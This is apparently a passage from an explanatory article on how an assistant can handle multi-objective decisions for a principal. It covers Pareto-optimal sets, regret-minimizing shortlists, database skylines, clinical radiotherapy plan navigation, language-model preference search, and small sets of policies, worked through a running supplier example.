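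With more objectives, the assistant can sort the options by total score, so that no later option can dominate an earlier one, and check each option against those it has kept. This gets slow when nearly every option survives. *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* (2009) uses a search tree to speed up the checks. Its algorithm needs about $n\log n$ comparisons on average for two objectives, even when every option survives. That average is unproven for three or more objectives, though simulations suggested similar growth.

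### Finding the set among policies

There are usually too many policies to list, but once the assistant fixes the weights, it can solve an ordinary single-reward planning problem to find a supported policy. With two objectives, it can try the two extreme weights first, then the weight where their solutions tie. In the supplier example, $w=0$ gives B and $w=1$ gives A. These tie at $w=1/2$, where C beats both. B and C tie at $w=4/9$, C and A tie at $w=4/7$, and no option beats them at either weight, so these five calculations find every supported option.

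This search can't find D because D is never best in a weighted sum. To find unsupported options like D, the assistant can maximize one objective while setting a minimum for each of the others. Asking for the lowest cost with a reliability of at least 6 gives D. Ceyhan (2026) calls this the $\epsilon$-constraint method in *ParetoChat* and adds a small bonus for the other objectives to break ties in favour of Pareto-optimal options.

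The assistant can also build the Pareto-optimal set by working backwards one stage at a time. This works because adding the same scores to two partial plans can't reverse the dominance between them. The same method fails for max regret. Suppose the principal buys twice and cares about the totals. The assistant can drop E immediately, which leaves ten pairs of proposals, seven of them Pareto-optimal. Buying once from A and once from B is one of the dominated pairs, because it totals (10,10) and buying twice from C totals (12,10).

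Policies that randomize their actions fill the gaps between supported policies, so with them every Pareto-optimal average is best under some weights. Whether that is good enough depends on whether the principal wants to balance the objectives on average or every time. In Hayes and colleagues' example, a commuter may want a good balance of cost and time over many trips or on each one, and these call for different methods.

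They also describe a case where considering several policies helped. Engineers trained a controller to engage a wet clutch quickly and smoothly, using one reward that combined both aims, and got acceptable results. A later study tried several ways of combining the aims and found better policies. A set of policies is also easier to discuss. If a robot breaks a vase, its operator can be told that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point. That is more useful than hearing that swerving would have lowered a combined score by 3.451.

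### What weighted sums miss

Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, shows how much of a Pareto-optimal set a weighted sum can leave out. Two criteria run from 0 to 1, with lower values better, and the available designs lie on the curve

$$c_2 = 1 - \tfrac12 c_1 - \tfrac12 c_1^2 .$$

Every point on this curve is Pareto-optimal. Frommann tried 99 weights from 0.01 to 0.99, and the weighted sum always picked one of the two ends, switching from one to the other as the weight passed 1/2. The balanced design, at about (0.56, 0.56), averages 0.56, while either end averages 0.5.

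Other scalarizations reached the middle. An achievement function, which measures the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, covered almost the whole curve. A desirability function, which multiplies the ratings for each criterion, avoided the ends because designs there rate zero on one criterion. The choices from fuzzy-logic rules were spread evenly, bunched in the middle or all at one end, depending on the rules. Frommann concludes that choosing a scalarization already imposes a preference. The curve was designed to expose the problem, so the study doesn't show how often real sets have this shape.

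The achievement function can also find D. D falls short of an ideal supplier scoring (9,9) by 6 on cost and 3 on reliability. When the weight on cost is between 3/11 and 2/5, D has the smallest maximum weighted shortfall of the five suppliers.

Leaving D off the list does no harm if the principal ranks suppliers by a weighted sum. But a principal who needs a single supplier with a reliability of at least 6 would then have to choose B, which scores two points lower than D on cost.

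### How partial knowledge shrinks the set

Past choices can shorten the list even when they don't determine the weights. Migliorelli (2022), in *Getting more from the skyline operator through restricted skylines, regret minimizing sets*, surveys methods for shortening it in databases, where the Pareto-optimal set is called a skyline. A flexible skyline uses a limited family of scoring functions, such as all weighted sums with weights in the consistent set $W$. An option is dropped if another scores at least as well under every function in the family. In robust ordinal regression, this relation is called necessary preference.

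There are two versions of the shorter list. The non-dominated set, ND, keeps every option that no single rival removes in this way. The potentially optimal set, PO, keeps only options that are strictly best for some permitted weights:

$$PO(W) = \{\,x : \text{for some } w\in W,\ S(x,w) > S(y,w) \text{ for all } y\ne x\,\}.$$

PO is always contained in ND, and ND in the full Pareto-optimal set.

For weighted sums, the assistant can find ND by scoring each option at the corners of $W$ and applying the ordinary dominance test to those scores. After the observed choice of (7,3) over (3,7), the corners are $w=1/2$ and $w=1$.

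| Proposal | Score at $w=1/2$ | Score at $w=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 9 |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 5.5 | 6 |
| D | 4.5 | 3 |
| E | 4.5 | 5 |

C is better than B, D and E in both columns, while A is better than C in one column and worse in the other. Of the four proposals that were Pareto-optimal before the choice, only A and C still are, and either could be the best.

ND and PO differ when the assistant knows less about $w$. If it knows only that $w$ is at least 1/5, PO excludes D, but ND still contains it because no single option beats D at both ends of the range. Once the assistant knows that $w$ is at least 1/4, C beats D throughout the range, so ND excludes D too. B remains until the lower limit reaches 4/9.

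Migliorelli reports that finding the corners once is much faster than solving a linear program for every pair. The quickest way to get PO is usually to compute ND first and then remove any option that a mixture of the others would beat.

The principal can also state limits directly. Fabris (2022), in *Flexible skylines, regret minimization and skyline ranking*, gives the example of one attribute being more important than another but no more than twice as important, which for two objectives puts $w$ between 1/2 and 2/3. Another example has seven footballers, four of them Pareto-optimal on goals and assists. If goals count for more than assists, the player with 13 goals and 4 assists beats everyone else. (Fabris also keeps a player with 9 goals and 6 assists, but that player's score is lower at every permitted weight.)

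Shortening the list can remove an option the principal wants if the assumption about how the principal chooses is wrong. The observed choice rules out D if the principal uses a weighted sum, but a principal who requires a minimum reliability might have made the same choice and still want D.

### How large the set gets

Without such knowledge, the list is often too long to be useful. Suppose $n$ options have independent random scores on $d$ objectives, with no ties, and let $E(n,d)$ be the expected number that are Pareto-optimal. Take the option that is worst on the last objective. It can't dominate any other option, so the rest contribute $E(n-1,d)$. All the others beat it on the last objective, so it survives only if it is Pareto-optimal on the remaining $d-1$. By symmetry, the chance of that is $E(n,d-1)/n$. Therefore

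$$E(n,d) = E(n-1,d) + \frac{E(n,d-1)}{n}, \qquad E(n,1)=1,$$

with $E(0,d)=0$ for two or more objectives. Hwang, Tsai and Chen (2011), in *Threshold phenomena in k-dominant skylines of random samples*, give an equivalent sum that dates from the 1960s.

Objectives usually conflict, which makes the set larger. Hwang and colleagues also consider options drawn evenly from a region where the scores can't add up to more than a fixed total, so that a high score on one objective leaves less room for the others. If an option falls short of that total by a fraction $t$, a random rival dominates it with probability $t^d$, and the expected number of survivors is

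$$n\int_0^1 d\,(1-t)^{d-1}(1-t^d)^{n-1}\,dt .$$

For 1,000 options, the two formulas give the following averages.

| Objectives | Independent scores | Scores limited by a shared total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 | 55 |
| 3 | 29 | 242 |
| 5 | 157 | 717 |

A principal could look through seven or eight options but probably not 157. With five conflicting objectives, the filter removes fewer than a third of the options, and real problems can have many more objectives. Hayes and colleagues mention an analysis of buying a single tank that considered about seventeen objectives.

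*A Survey of Skyline Query Processing* (2017) points out that the Pareto-optimal set doesn't grow in proportion to the list, so the assistant can't predict the set's size by filtering a sample and scaling up. With two independent objectives, an average of about 5.2 out of 100 options are Pareto-optimal, compared with about 7.5 out of 1,000. Scaling up from a sample of 100 would predict 52 for the full 1,000.

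Shortening the list by removing every option that another beats on most objectives can leave no options at all, because options can beat one another in a circle. Hwang and colleagues give five options on five objectives that are all Pareto-optimal, yet none survives if a rival needs to win on only four. For random scores and a fixed number of objectives, they prove that the expected number of survivors under any such rule tends to zero as the list grows.

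### How clinicians choose from the set

Radiotherapy planners already work with Pareto-optimal sets. A plan must deliver enough radiation to the tumour while sparing nearby organs, so the software computes plans with different trade-offs. The clinician moves a slider for each objective, and the software blends the stored plans to show the result immediately. *A parallel algorithm for generating Pareto‐optimal radiosurgery treatment plans* describes a method that computes 441 plans, one for every combination of 21 settings on two sliders, in under two minutes.

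In *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians* (Müller, Shih and colleagues, 2017), physicians navigated such sets for 22 patients they had already treated. Dosimetrists, who normally design the plans, had made the original plans with similar software. Two weeks after navigating the sets, the physicians compared the two plans for each patient without knowing which was which.

| Preferred plan | Brain tumours | Prostate cancer | Prostate cancer, second physician |
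|---|---|---|---|
| Physician's | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Dosimetrist's | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| No preference | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The planning physicians preferred their own choice for 5 of the 22 patients and the dosimetrist's for 12. The differences weren't statistically significant, and the physicians judged every plan acceptable. Still, nothing in the results suggests that people are happier with a trade-off because they picked it themselves. Both groups chose from Pareto-optimal sets, so the study can't show whether seeing a set is better than getting a single recommendation.

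Navigation took the physicians an average of 10 minutes for prostate plans and 16 for brain plans, and these times fell to 7 and 15 minutes with practice. Müller and colleagues estimated that physicians spend about 7 minutes on a prostate plan and 20 to 25 on a brain plan in the usual process, so the new process saved them time only on brain plans. Planners saved time on both. The physicians also said that they understood the trade-offs better after moving the sliders.

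More objectives make navigation harder. In *Advantages and limitations of navigation‐based multicriteria optimization (MCO)*, a study of head and neck cancer, navigation took 27 minutes on average, and planners used only nine sliders although they had selected 15 objectives. The study does not establish whether navigation improves decisions for individual patients. *A new strategy for volumetric-modulated arc therapy planning* reports that the final plan varies appreciably with the physician's experience, and that choosing a plan is especially demanding for physicians with little navigation experience.

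### Language models that search the set

If a list is too long to read, a language model could search it using a description of what the principal wants. Jovine, Ye and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *LISTEN to Your Preferences*. They tested it on problems involving flights, headphones and a university exam timetable with 4,938 Pareto-optimal schedules. They cite the psychologist Barry Schwartz for the concern that inspecting many options leads to fatigue and poor decisions, though their experiments don't measure either.

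LISTEN has two versions. In LISTEN-U, the model proposes weights, reads the full description of the highest-scoring option, and revises the weights. In LISTEN-T, the model picks a winner from each of several random batches of options, then chooses among the winners. LISTEN-T used 24 batches of 32 in the main experiments, so any particular exam schedule had only about a one in seven chance of appearing in any of them.

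Both versions tended to do better than random choice, equal weights or asking the model to rank everything at once. Removing firm requirements from the description, such as a strict budget for headphones, improved LISTEN-U's results but made little difference to LISTEN-T's. One would expect this if LISTEN-U's weighted sums can't express a firm limit.

Jovine and colleagues tested LISTEN without live users, by comparing its picks with one expert's ranking of 11 to 16 options for each problem. They also gave the expert's description to other people, along with tools for sorting and filtering. Some found excellent options, but many chose options the expert hadn't ranked. Four attempts per problem are weak evidence about people in general, but they suggest that a written description leaves much about the writer's preferences unspecified.

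ParetoChat, which Ceyhan developed at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, keeps the principal involved. The principal makes a request in plain words, such as faster delivery or a compromise between two earlier solutions. A language model translates the request into weights, targets, priorities or limits, and ordinary optimization software finds a solution. The principal can save it, reject it or ask for another.

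Ceyhan tested the system with a simulated user, a language model that saw a score for each solution but not the formula behind it. The table compares ParetoChat with two older methods when that formula was a weighted sum. In NIMBUS, the user specifies which objectives should improve and which may get worse, and in the reference-point method, the user gives target values. Each entry gives the average number of solutions viewed, then how many of 30 runs found the best one.

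| Problem | ParetoChat | NIMBUS | Reference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting items, two objectives | 5.3 / 15 | 14.0 / 22 | 13.3 / 7 |
| Selecting items, three objectives | 6.1 / 1 | 17.8 / 0 | 18.1 / 7 |
| Selecting items, four objectives | 5.6 / 5 | 14.8 / 3 | 19.5 / 14 |
| Dividing a set into groups, two objectives | 5.6 / 20 | 10.5 / 17 | 9.5 / 19 |

ParetoChat showed far fewer solutions than the older methods and did about as well with two objectives, but it was less reliable with three or four. When Ceyhan told the simulated user to continue for at least 15 rounds, the number of successful runs with three objectives rose from 1 to 9, with about 11 solutions viewed. When the hidden formula wasn't a weighted sum, ParetoChat's final choices were worse than those of the other two methods on every problem.

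In a demonstration on past courier assignments, the user repeatedly asked for the smallest possible delivery delay, but the system kept translating the request into weighted sums. It gave delay absolute priority only when the user named the method, and the resulting solution was dominated by an earlier one. Ceyhan reports no measure of whether the demonstration led to better assignments.

A simulated user that applies a fixed formula is also more consistent than most people. Ceyhan cites observations by Korhonen and Wallenius (1997) that decision makers return to options they had discarded, make mistakes, and often stop after a few rounds. Their final choice can depend on where they started. An assistant that later treats such a choice as evidence about the weights should allow for error.

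### Preferences from people the assistant can't tell apart

AI alignment researchers have used Pareto optimality to handle mixed feedback from people with different values. Suppose one manager chooses (7,3) over (3,7), another chooses the reverse, and the assistant doesn't know that the choices came from two people. A single weighted sum fits both choices only at $w=1/2$, which may suit neither manager.

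Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, learn a set of reward functions or policies instead of one. Their method, POPL, treats each comparison as a separate objective, which a candidate passes if it ranks the two options correctly. In the example, a candidate with $w$ above 1/2 passes the first manager's comparison and a candidate with $w$ below 1/2 passes the second's, so neither dominates the other.

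POPL builds its set by repeated selection:

1. Put the comparisons in random order.
2. Keep only the candidates that pass the first comparison. If none pass, keep them all.
3. Continue down the list until one candidate or no comparison is left.
4. Repeat with new random orders to fill a new pool, change its members slightly at random, and start again.

Different orders give priority to different people's comparisons, so the pool can retain candidates for each group without anyone labelling the groups. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that, with error-free comparisons, the best policy for each group is Pareto-optimal in this sense. A Pareto-optimal policy need not be the best for any group, so the set may also contain policies that suit nobody. The assistant still needs a few comparisons from a particular group to pick the right policy for it.

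In a small navigation task, one group wanted an agent to use the top door and another the bottom door. POPL found a policy for each group, while training several policies in the usual way served only one. A larger test used Llama 2 7B and a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Jailbreaks are prompts that put these two aims in conflict. The table shows how often the learned rewards failed on jailbreaks and how accurate they were on helpfulness. The cautious versions rate a response by the low end of its possible scores instead of the average.

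| Method | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| POPL | 17.6% | 66.1% |
| POPL, cautious | 15.0% | 65.7% |
| Distributional learning | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional learning, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Distributional learning predicts a range of scores for each response. Its cautious version did slightly better than POPL's on both measures, so the gain on this task doesn't depend on looking for Pareto-optimal candidates. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues argue that POPL has the advantage in sequential decisions, because each reward function in its set describes one group's values throughout the sequence.

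Two 2026 projects address related problems. MAESTRO serves users who weight objectives differently, but its designers must define those objectives first. Drago and colleagues tried to learn the objectives from comparisons, but only partly succeeded.

### Whether more is always better

Dominance assumes that everyone agrees which direction is better on each objective. Wolfert (2026), in *Monetisation and Cost Function Scalarisation Cannot Guarantee Valid Multi-Criteria Decision-Making*, objected that this is often false. A person may want a value close to a target, and two people may want opposite things. An operations manager might like a longer project schedule because it leaves a margin for delays, while a commercial manager wants earlier revenue. Filtering out dominated options can then remove the best one before anyone sees it. Wolfert notes that the best option is guaranteed to survive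 only if preferences always increase in the directions the filter assumes.

In the supplier example, suppose the principal distrusts very low prices and wants a cost score as close to 5 as possible. E scores exactly 5, but the assistant has already dropped it because C is cheaper and more reliable.

The best reply is to filter on how much the principal likes each result rather than on the raw measurement. Wolfert's method also begins by converting measurements into preferences. If the assistant replaces each cost score with its distance from 5, with smaller distances better, E has the best value on that objective and stays on the list. A drops out instead, because B is equally far from the target and more reliable. When people disagree, the assistant can treat each person's rating as a separate objective, though this makes the set larger. If there is only one objective and two people want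 exactly opposite things on it, no option dominates any other.

This reply works only if the assistant knows about the target or the disagreement, which it can't learn from the original scores. The direction the principal prefers on one objective also must not reverse depending on another objective. Pareto filtering therefore still needs some information about preferences, though less than choosing weights does. The direction is rarely in doubt for objectives such as patient survival, but the assistant should ask about price or project length before it removes any options.

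### When nobody is available to choose

Finding the Pareto-optimal set doesn't determine which option to choose. Frommann notes that someone who needs a single design has to add a scalar objective or an equivalent model of preferences. If the principal can't be reached, the assistant has to use a rule such as minimax regret. With weighted sums, it can apply minimax regret to the filtered list without increasing the maximum regret, because for every option it removed, the list contains one with no more regret at any weight.

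Some decisions are made too often for anyone to review the Pareto-optimal options each time. Just Eat Takeaway, for example, assigns couriers on a regular schedule, using weights or priorities fixed in advance. When there is no time pressure, its staff can explore past cases with ParetoChat and adjust those weights or priorities. Ceyhan also proposes inferring preferences from the records of these sessions.

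The options the assistant shows limit what it can learn from the principal's choice. No weights would make D the best option, so a principal who picks it may not be using a weighted sum at all. The assistant would miss this evidence if it showed only the supported options.

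## Short menus with a regret guarantee

A single recommendation can be far from what some principals want, and a full list of Pareto-optimal options can be too long to read. An assistant can instead show a shortlist and let the principal pick. A well-chosen shortlist can guarantee that its best option is close to the best one available, whatever the principal's weights are.

### The max regret of a shortlist

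Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, extend max regret from one option to a shortlist $M$. They assume that the principal takes whichever shortlisted option scores highest:

$$MR(M,W) = \max_{w\in W}\Big[\max_{y\in X} S(y,w) - \max_{x\in M} S(x,w)\Big].$$

The imaginary opponent still sees the assistant's decision before picking the weights, but now the principal moves last.

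When the weight $w$ on low cost can be anywhere from 0 to 1, the best pair of suppliers is A and B. Principals with $w$ above 1/2 take A and the others take B. C scores higher than both when $w$ is between 4/9 and 4/7. The pair's regret is largest at $w=1/2$, where A and B both score 5 and C scores 5.5. Its max regret is 0.5, compared with 4 for C, the best single option.

C isn't in the best pair because it falls short at both ends of the range. It scores four points less than B for a principal who cares only about reliability, and three less than A for one who cares only about cost. Pairing C with A or B removes only one of these losses. With A and C on the shortlist, the principal who cares only about reliability still loses four points, the same as with C alone. A and B are each a terrible choice for some principals, but when both are on the shortlist, those principals can choose the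 other one.

An assistant therefore can't build a good shortlist by sorting the options by max regret and taking the top few. The top two would be C and E, which together are no better than C alone, and A and B would come last. Viappiani and Boutilier give an example with five items where the best single choice has a max regret of 0.5 and every pair that includes it has a max regret of at least 0.45. The best pair has a max regret of only 0.07, although its two members have 0.65 and 0.75 on their own.

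A shortlist's regret can peak where two of its options tie, as it does for A and B, so checking the corners of $W$ is no longer enough. The assistant can divide $W$ according to which shortlisted option the principal would choose, calculate each option's ordinary max regret within its own part, and use the largest. This takes $k$ ordinary calculations for a shortlist of $k$ options. A's part runs from 1/2 to 1 and B's from 0 to 1/2, and each option has a max regret of 0.5 in its part.

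### Choosing a few options from a database

Database researchers arrived at a similar idea while looking for an alternative to two standard queries. One ranks items by score but requires the user's weights, and the other returns the whole Pareto-optimal set. In 2010, Nanongkai, Das Sarma and colleagues, in *Regret-Minimizing Representative Databases*, proposed returning $k$ items that minimize the largest regret ratio, which is relative regret (the loss as a share of the best available score) for a whole shortlist:

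$$RR(M) = \max_{w}\frac{\max_{y\in X} S(y,w)-\max_{x\in M} S(x,w)}{\max_{y\in X} S(y,w)}.$$

For A and B, this ratio is 0.5/5.5, or about 9%. It stays the same if someone rescores cost out of thirty, or lists cars by kilometres per litre instead of miles per gallon, provided all non-negative weights are allowed. As with max regret, adding an item that is never best for anyone doesn't change the ratio.

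Their greedy algorithm adds one option at a time:

1. Start with the option that scores highest on the first objective.
2. For every other option, find the weights at which it beats the whole shortlist by the largest share of its own score.
3. Add the option with the largest share.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the shortlist has $k$ options or nothing beats it at any weights.

Step 2 is a linear program. For a candidate $p$, it scales the weights $v$ so that $p$ scores exactly 1, and then finds the largest margin $t$:

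$$\max_{v,\,t}\ t \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i v_i(p_i-x_i)\ge t \ \text{ for every } x\in M,\quad \sum_i v_i p_i = 1,\quad v_i\ge 0.$$

The algorithm starts with supplier A. It adds B next because B can beat A by 8/9 of B's own score, a larger margin than any other proposal can achieve. If there is room for a third, it adds C, which has a margin of 1/11, and the regret falls to zero.

The general method behind this algorithm has no guarantee with three or more objectives. Nanongkai and colleagues' other algorithm, Cube, does have one. For $d$ objectives, it works as follows:

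1. Shortlist the best option on each of the first $d-1$ objectives.
2. Divide the range of each of those objectives into $t$ equal intervals, which sorts the options into at most $t^{d-1}$ cells.
3. From each cell, add the option that scores highest on the last objective.

Let $c_i$ be the highest score on objective $i$. Any option that Cube leaves out shares a cell with a shortlisted one that is at least as good on the last objective and at most $c_i/t$ worse on each of the others. Let $m$ be the largest value of $w_i c_i$ among the first $d-1$ objectives. The principal's loss is then at most $(d-1)m/t$. The shortlist also contains an option that scores at least $m$, because step 1 put it there. The best available score is the loss plus the shortlist's best score, so

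$$RR(M) \le \frac{(d-1)m/t}{(d-1)m/t+m} = \frac{d-1}{t+d-1}.$$

This bound doesn't depend on the number of available options. With two objectives, a menu of $k$ options guarantees a regret ratio of at most $1/k$. For a menu of two suppliers, that guarantee is only 50%, but Cube picks A and B, whose regret ratio is much lower.

### How long the shortlist has to be

The number of options needed depends heavily on the number of objectives, $d$. *Efficient Algorithms for k-Regret Minimizing Sets* (Agarwal, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) proves that, up to a constant that depends on $d$, $(1/\varepsilon)^{(d-1)/2}$ options are always enough for a regret ratio of $\varepsilon$, and that some databases need this many. The table compares this bound with Cube for a ratio of 10%.

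| Objectives | Options Cube needs for its guarantee | $(1/\varepsilon)^{(d-1)/2}$, constant left out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 3 |
| 3 | 326 | 10 |
| 5 | 1,679,620 | 100 |

A case with two objectives shows why no method can avoid some loss. Suppose very many options are evenly spaced along a quarter circle centered at the origin. Any shortlist of ten leaves a gap of at least 90/11 degrees somewhere. A principal whose weights point to the middle of that gap loses at least $1-\cos(45°/11)$, or about 0.25%.

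Regret ratios on real data are usually lower than in the worst case. With two objectives and a menu of ten items, Nanongkai and colleagues found ratios of at most 1% on all their datasets. With six objectives and a menu of 20, the greedy algorithm kept the ratio to 16% or less. On three real datasets of up to 127,931 items, the best algorithm stayed under 1% with a menu of ten, but on a fourth, with nine objectives, the greedy algorithm's ratio was almost 17%. Nanongkai and colleagues suggest showing about twice as many items as there are objectives, which kept the ratio below 20% in their tests.

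Finding the best possible shortlist is harder than finding a good one. Nanongkai and colleagues suspected that the problem was NP-hard. Agarwal and colleagues proved this for three or more objectives in a version where the shortlist only has to match the second-best available option, or one ranked lower. Their proof treats the options as the corners of a solid with flat faces. If two corners share an edge, they are the top two options for some weights, so the shortlist must include at least one of them. The smallest shortlist that loses nothing is therefore the smallest set of corners that includes at least one end of every edge, and finding such a set is known to be hard. With two objectives, the problem can be solved exactly in polynomial time.

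Agarwal and colleagues also give an approximation algorithm. If $s$ options are enough for a regret ratio of $\varepsilon$, it finds a shortlist of order $s\log s$ with a regret ratio of at most $2\varepsilon$. A faster algorithm keeps a small set of options that approximates the outline of the full set. In their tests, its maximum regret ratio was worse, but it did about as well as the first for 90% to 95% of weights.

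### Ranks instead of scores

A regret ratio can look small when the loss is serious. Xiao and Li (2021), in *Rank-Regret Minimization*, point out that a wine rated just under 80 out of 100 has a regret ratio of only about 0.2, yet shops almost never sell wines rated that low. Like relative regret for single options, the ratio depends on where each scale starts. In their example with seven items and two objectives, adding 4 to every score on the second objective changes the best single choice to the item that is worst on that objective.

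Rank-regret avoids both problems by counting places instead of points. For given weights, it is the rank of the best shortlisted option among all those available, and the assistant minimizes the worst such rank:

$$\max_{w\in W}\ \min_{x\in M}\ \mathrm{rank}(x,w).$$

Changing the units or the zero point of a scale doesn't affect this, as long as the set of possible weights is converted to match. Rank-regret also doesn't measure how far apart the options are, as in the supplier example.

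| Shortlist | Max regret | Regret ratio | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 4 | 44% | 3 |
| A and C | 4 | 44% | 3 |
| A and D | 3 | 33% | 3 |
| B and C | 3 | 33% | 2 |
| C and D | 3 | 33% | 2 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 9% | 2 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0% | 1 |

Three pairs of proposals always include one of the principal's top two, whatever the principal's weights are. These pairs are equally good by rank, but the principal could lose six times as many points with either of the other two pairs as with A and B.

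Any guarantee on the worst rank also has to depend on the size of the database. Suppose 10,000 options lie along the quarter circle and the assistant shortlists ten of them, nine degrees apart, starting 4.5 degrees from one end. No principal loses more than about 0.3% of the best score, but some prefer around a thousand other options to anything on the shortlist. Xiao and Li prove that for some databases of $n$ options, the worst rank for any shortlist of $r$ is at least proportional to $n/r$. For large databases, they suggest reporting the rank as a percentage of $n$. They also minimize rank-regret over a restricted set of weights, which lets an assistant use what it has learned from past choices. Finding the best shortlist by rank is again NP-hard with three or more objectives.

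### Why the best shortlist is also a good question

When the principal picks from a shortlist, the choice reveals something about the weights. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that, under certain conditions, the options most worth recommending are also the ones that reveal most.

Let $W_x$ be the weights at which the principal would pick $x$ from the shortlist $M$. After that answer, the assistant can recommend the minimax-regret option for $W_x$. They judge a question by the regret that remains after the least helpful answer:

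$$WR(M) = \max_{x\in M} MMR(W_x).$$

The proof has three steps.

1. A shortlist is at least as good as a question as it is as a recommendation, so $WR(M)\le MR(M,W)$. Once the principal has picked $x$, the assistant can always recommend $x$ itself, and may find something better.
2. Any question can be turned into a shortlist that is just as good. For each possible answer $x$, put the minimax-regret option for $W_x$ on a new shortlist $M'$. Whatever the principal's weights are, $M'$ contains an option with a regret of at most $WR(M)$, so $MR(M',W)\le WR(M)$.
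3. Let $M^*$ be the shortlist of at most $k$ options with the smallest max regret. For any question $M$ of that size, $WR(M^*)\le MR(M^*,W)\le MR(M',W)\le WR(M)$. No question of that size can therefore beat $M^*$.

In the supplier example, asking the principal to choose between A and B leaves a max regret of 0.5 after either answer. The current-solution strategy would start by comparing C with B, which could leave a max regret of 0.89. The best shortlist is always a best question, but the reverse isn't always true. Asking about D and E would work as well as asking about A and B, because D and E also tie at $w=1/2$ and so divide the weights in the same way. As a shortlist, though, D and E have a max regret of 4. Step 2 repairs that shortlist by replacing D with B and E with A.

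The result assumes that the principal always picks the best option shown. It applies only to questions that ask for a favourite among $k$ available options, and it covers only the effect of the next question, so a different first question might be better for an assistant that plans to ask several. Within these limits, the assistant can use the same menu to recommend options and to learn about the principal's preferences, and the principal can decide after each shortlist whether to take an option or continue.

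The second step of the proof also gives a fast way to search for a shortlist. The assistant starts with any shortlist, applies the replacement repeatedly, and stops when the regret no longer falls. This can end at a shortlist that isn't the best, so the starting point matters. *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) reports times for a version that uses probabilities instead of worst cases. With 506 options, an exact search took two weeks for the best question and two days for the best shortlist, while repeated replacement took 0.05 seconds.

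A principal who wants a very small loss may have to go through several shortlists. Zheng and Chen (2020), in *Sorting-based Interactive Regret Minimization*, estimate that a single list would need about 1,000 items to guarantee a loss of at most 1% with ten objectives. They describe an earlier method that showed five items at a time and took 21 rounds to reach 0.1% with four objectives and 10,000 items. They propose having the principal sort each shortlist. In their example of items scoring (10,1), (9,2) and (8,5), naming the first as the favourite shows that $w$ is at least 2/3, while sorting all three in that order shows that it is at least 3/4.

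### When the principal picks the wrong option

The guarantee for a shortlist depends on the principal choosing the best option from it. If a principal who cares only about cost picks B by mistake, the loss is eight points, twice the largest possible loss with C. The mistake also misleads the assistant, which would conclude that $w$ is at most 1/2 and keep recommending B. Viappiani and Boutilier say that the regret version of their method doesn't deal naturally with such errors.

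A shortlist keeps its advantage even if the principal occasionally chooses wrongly. Suppose the principal picks the worse of A and B with probability $q$. The largest expected regret is then $8q$ whenever $q$ is above 1/16. At $q=1/10$ it is 0.8, far below C's 4. The two are equal only at $q=1/2$, when the principal is choosing at random. A principal who can't tolerate even one bad outcome might still prefer to be given C.

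The effect of the principal's errors on the equivalence between shortlists and questions depends on the form of those errors. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, study the equivalence using a probability distribution over the weights, so a surprising answer makes some weights less likely without ruling them out. If the principal picks each inferior option with the same small probability, the best shortlist of at most $k$ options is still a best question with at most $k$ options. The words "at most" matter because each extra option adds another chance of error, so a longer list can be worse.

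Under the Bradley–Terry model, mistakes are more common when the options are closer in score. If a certain gap in score leads to mistakes 27% of the time, a gap five times as wide leads to them less than 1% of the time. When mistakes are possible, the best shortlist may not be exactly the best question, but it is provably close, and Viappiani and Boutilier found the difference small in practice.

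### Small sets of policies

The same approach works for policies. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, from August 2026, considers a rescue team that must train for a disaster before it knows which roads will be blocked. The team can't practise a separate plan for every possible layout, but it can prepare a few. If $\mathcal M$ is a finite list of possible decision processes and $V^*(P)$ is the best value achievable in process $P$, the problem is to find $k$ policies that give

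$$\min_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k}\ \max_{P\in\mathcal M}\ \min_{i}\ \big[V^*(P)-V(P,\pi_i)\big].$$

Each policy must choose its action deterministically, using only the current state. A policy with memory could identify which process it was in and change its behaviour, so it would amount to several policies in one.

The problem is NP-hard even for $k=1$. The proof uses the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a logical formula, where a clause is a condition such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". It builds one decision process per clause. A policy's actions assign the values, and the reward is 1 if they satisfy the clause. A single policy has zero regret exactly when its assignment satisfies the whole formula. These processes differ in their transitions, so the proof doesn't show that the problem is NP-hard when only the principal's weights are unknown.

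Any $k$ policies divide the processes into groups, according to which policy serves each process best. The paper's exact algorithm, KAPS, therefore searches over groupings and finds the minimax-regret policy for each group. An outer search assigns processes to groups one at a time, starting with those hardest to serve with a shared policy. Adding a process to a group can never lower the group's minimax regret, so the search can abandon a partial grouping once its regret is no lower than the best solution's so far. An inner search finds each group's policy by fixing or forbidding one action at a time. With two policies, KAPS found provably optimal solutions in around 100 seconds for up to 100 processes, or for processes with about 500 states.

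On all six kinds of test problem, the largest drop in regret came from adding a second policy. Two policies were enough to eliminate regret in a power-management problem and in a game about crossing a frozen lake. Adding more sometimes reduced regret further, but by less each time. The test problems had between five and 18 processes, so two policies might remove less of the regret in a problem with more varied possibilities. The supplier example follows the same pattern, with max regret falling from 4 to 0.5 to 0 as the shortlist grows from one supplier to three.

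This work assumes the true process is known before anyone selects a policy. The rescue team surveys the area first and can then calculate which of its plans is best. When the unknown is what the principal wants, usually no survey can reveal it, and the principal has to choose. The guarantee then holds only if the principal can tell which policy they prefer. That is harder with policies than with suppliers, because a policy's results may depend on chance and build up over many steps. The assistant would need to show each policy's expected result on every objective, and the spread of results if the principal cares about single outcomes.

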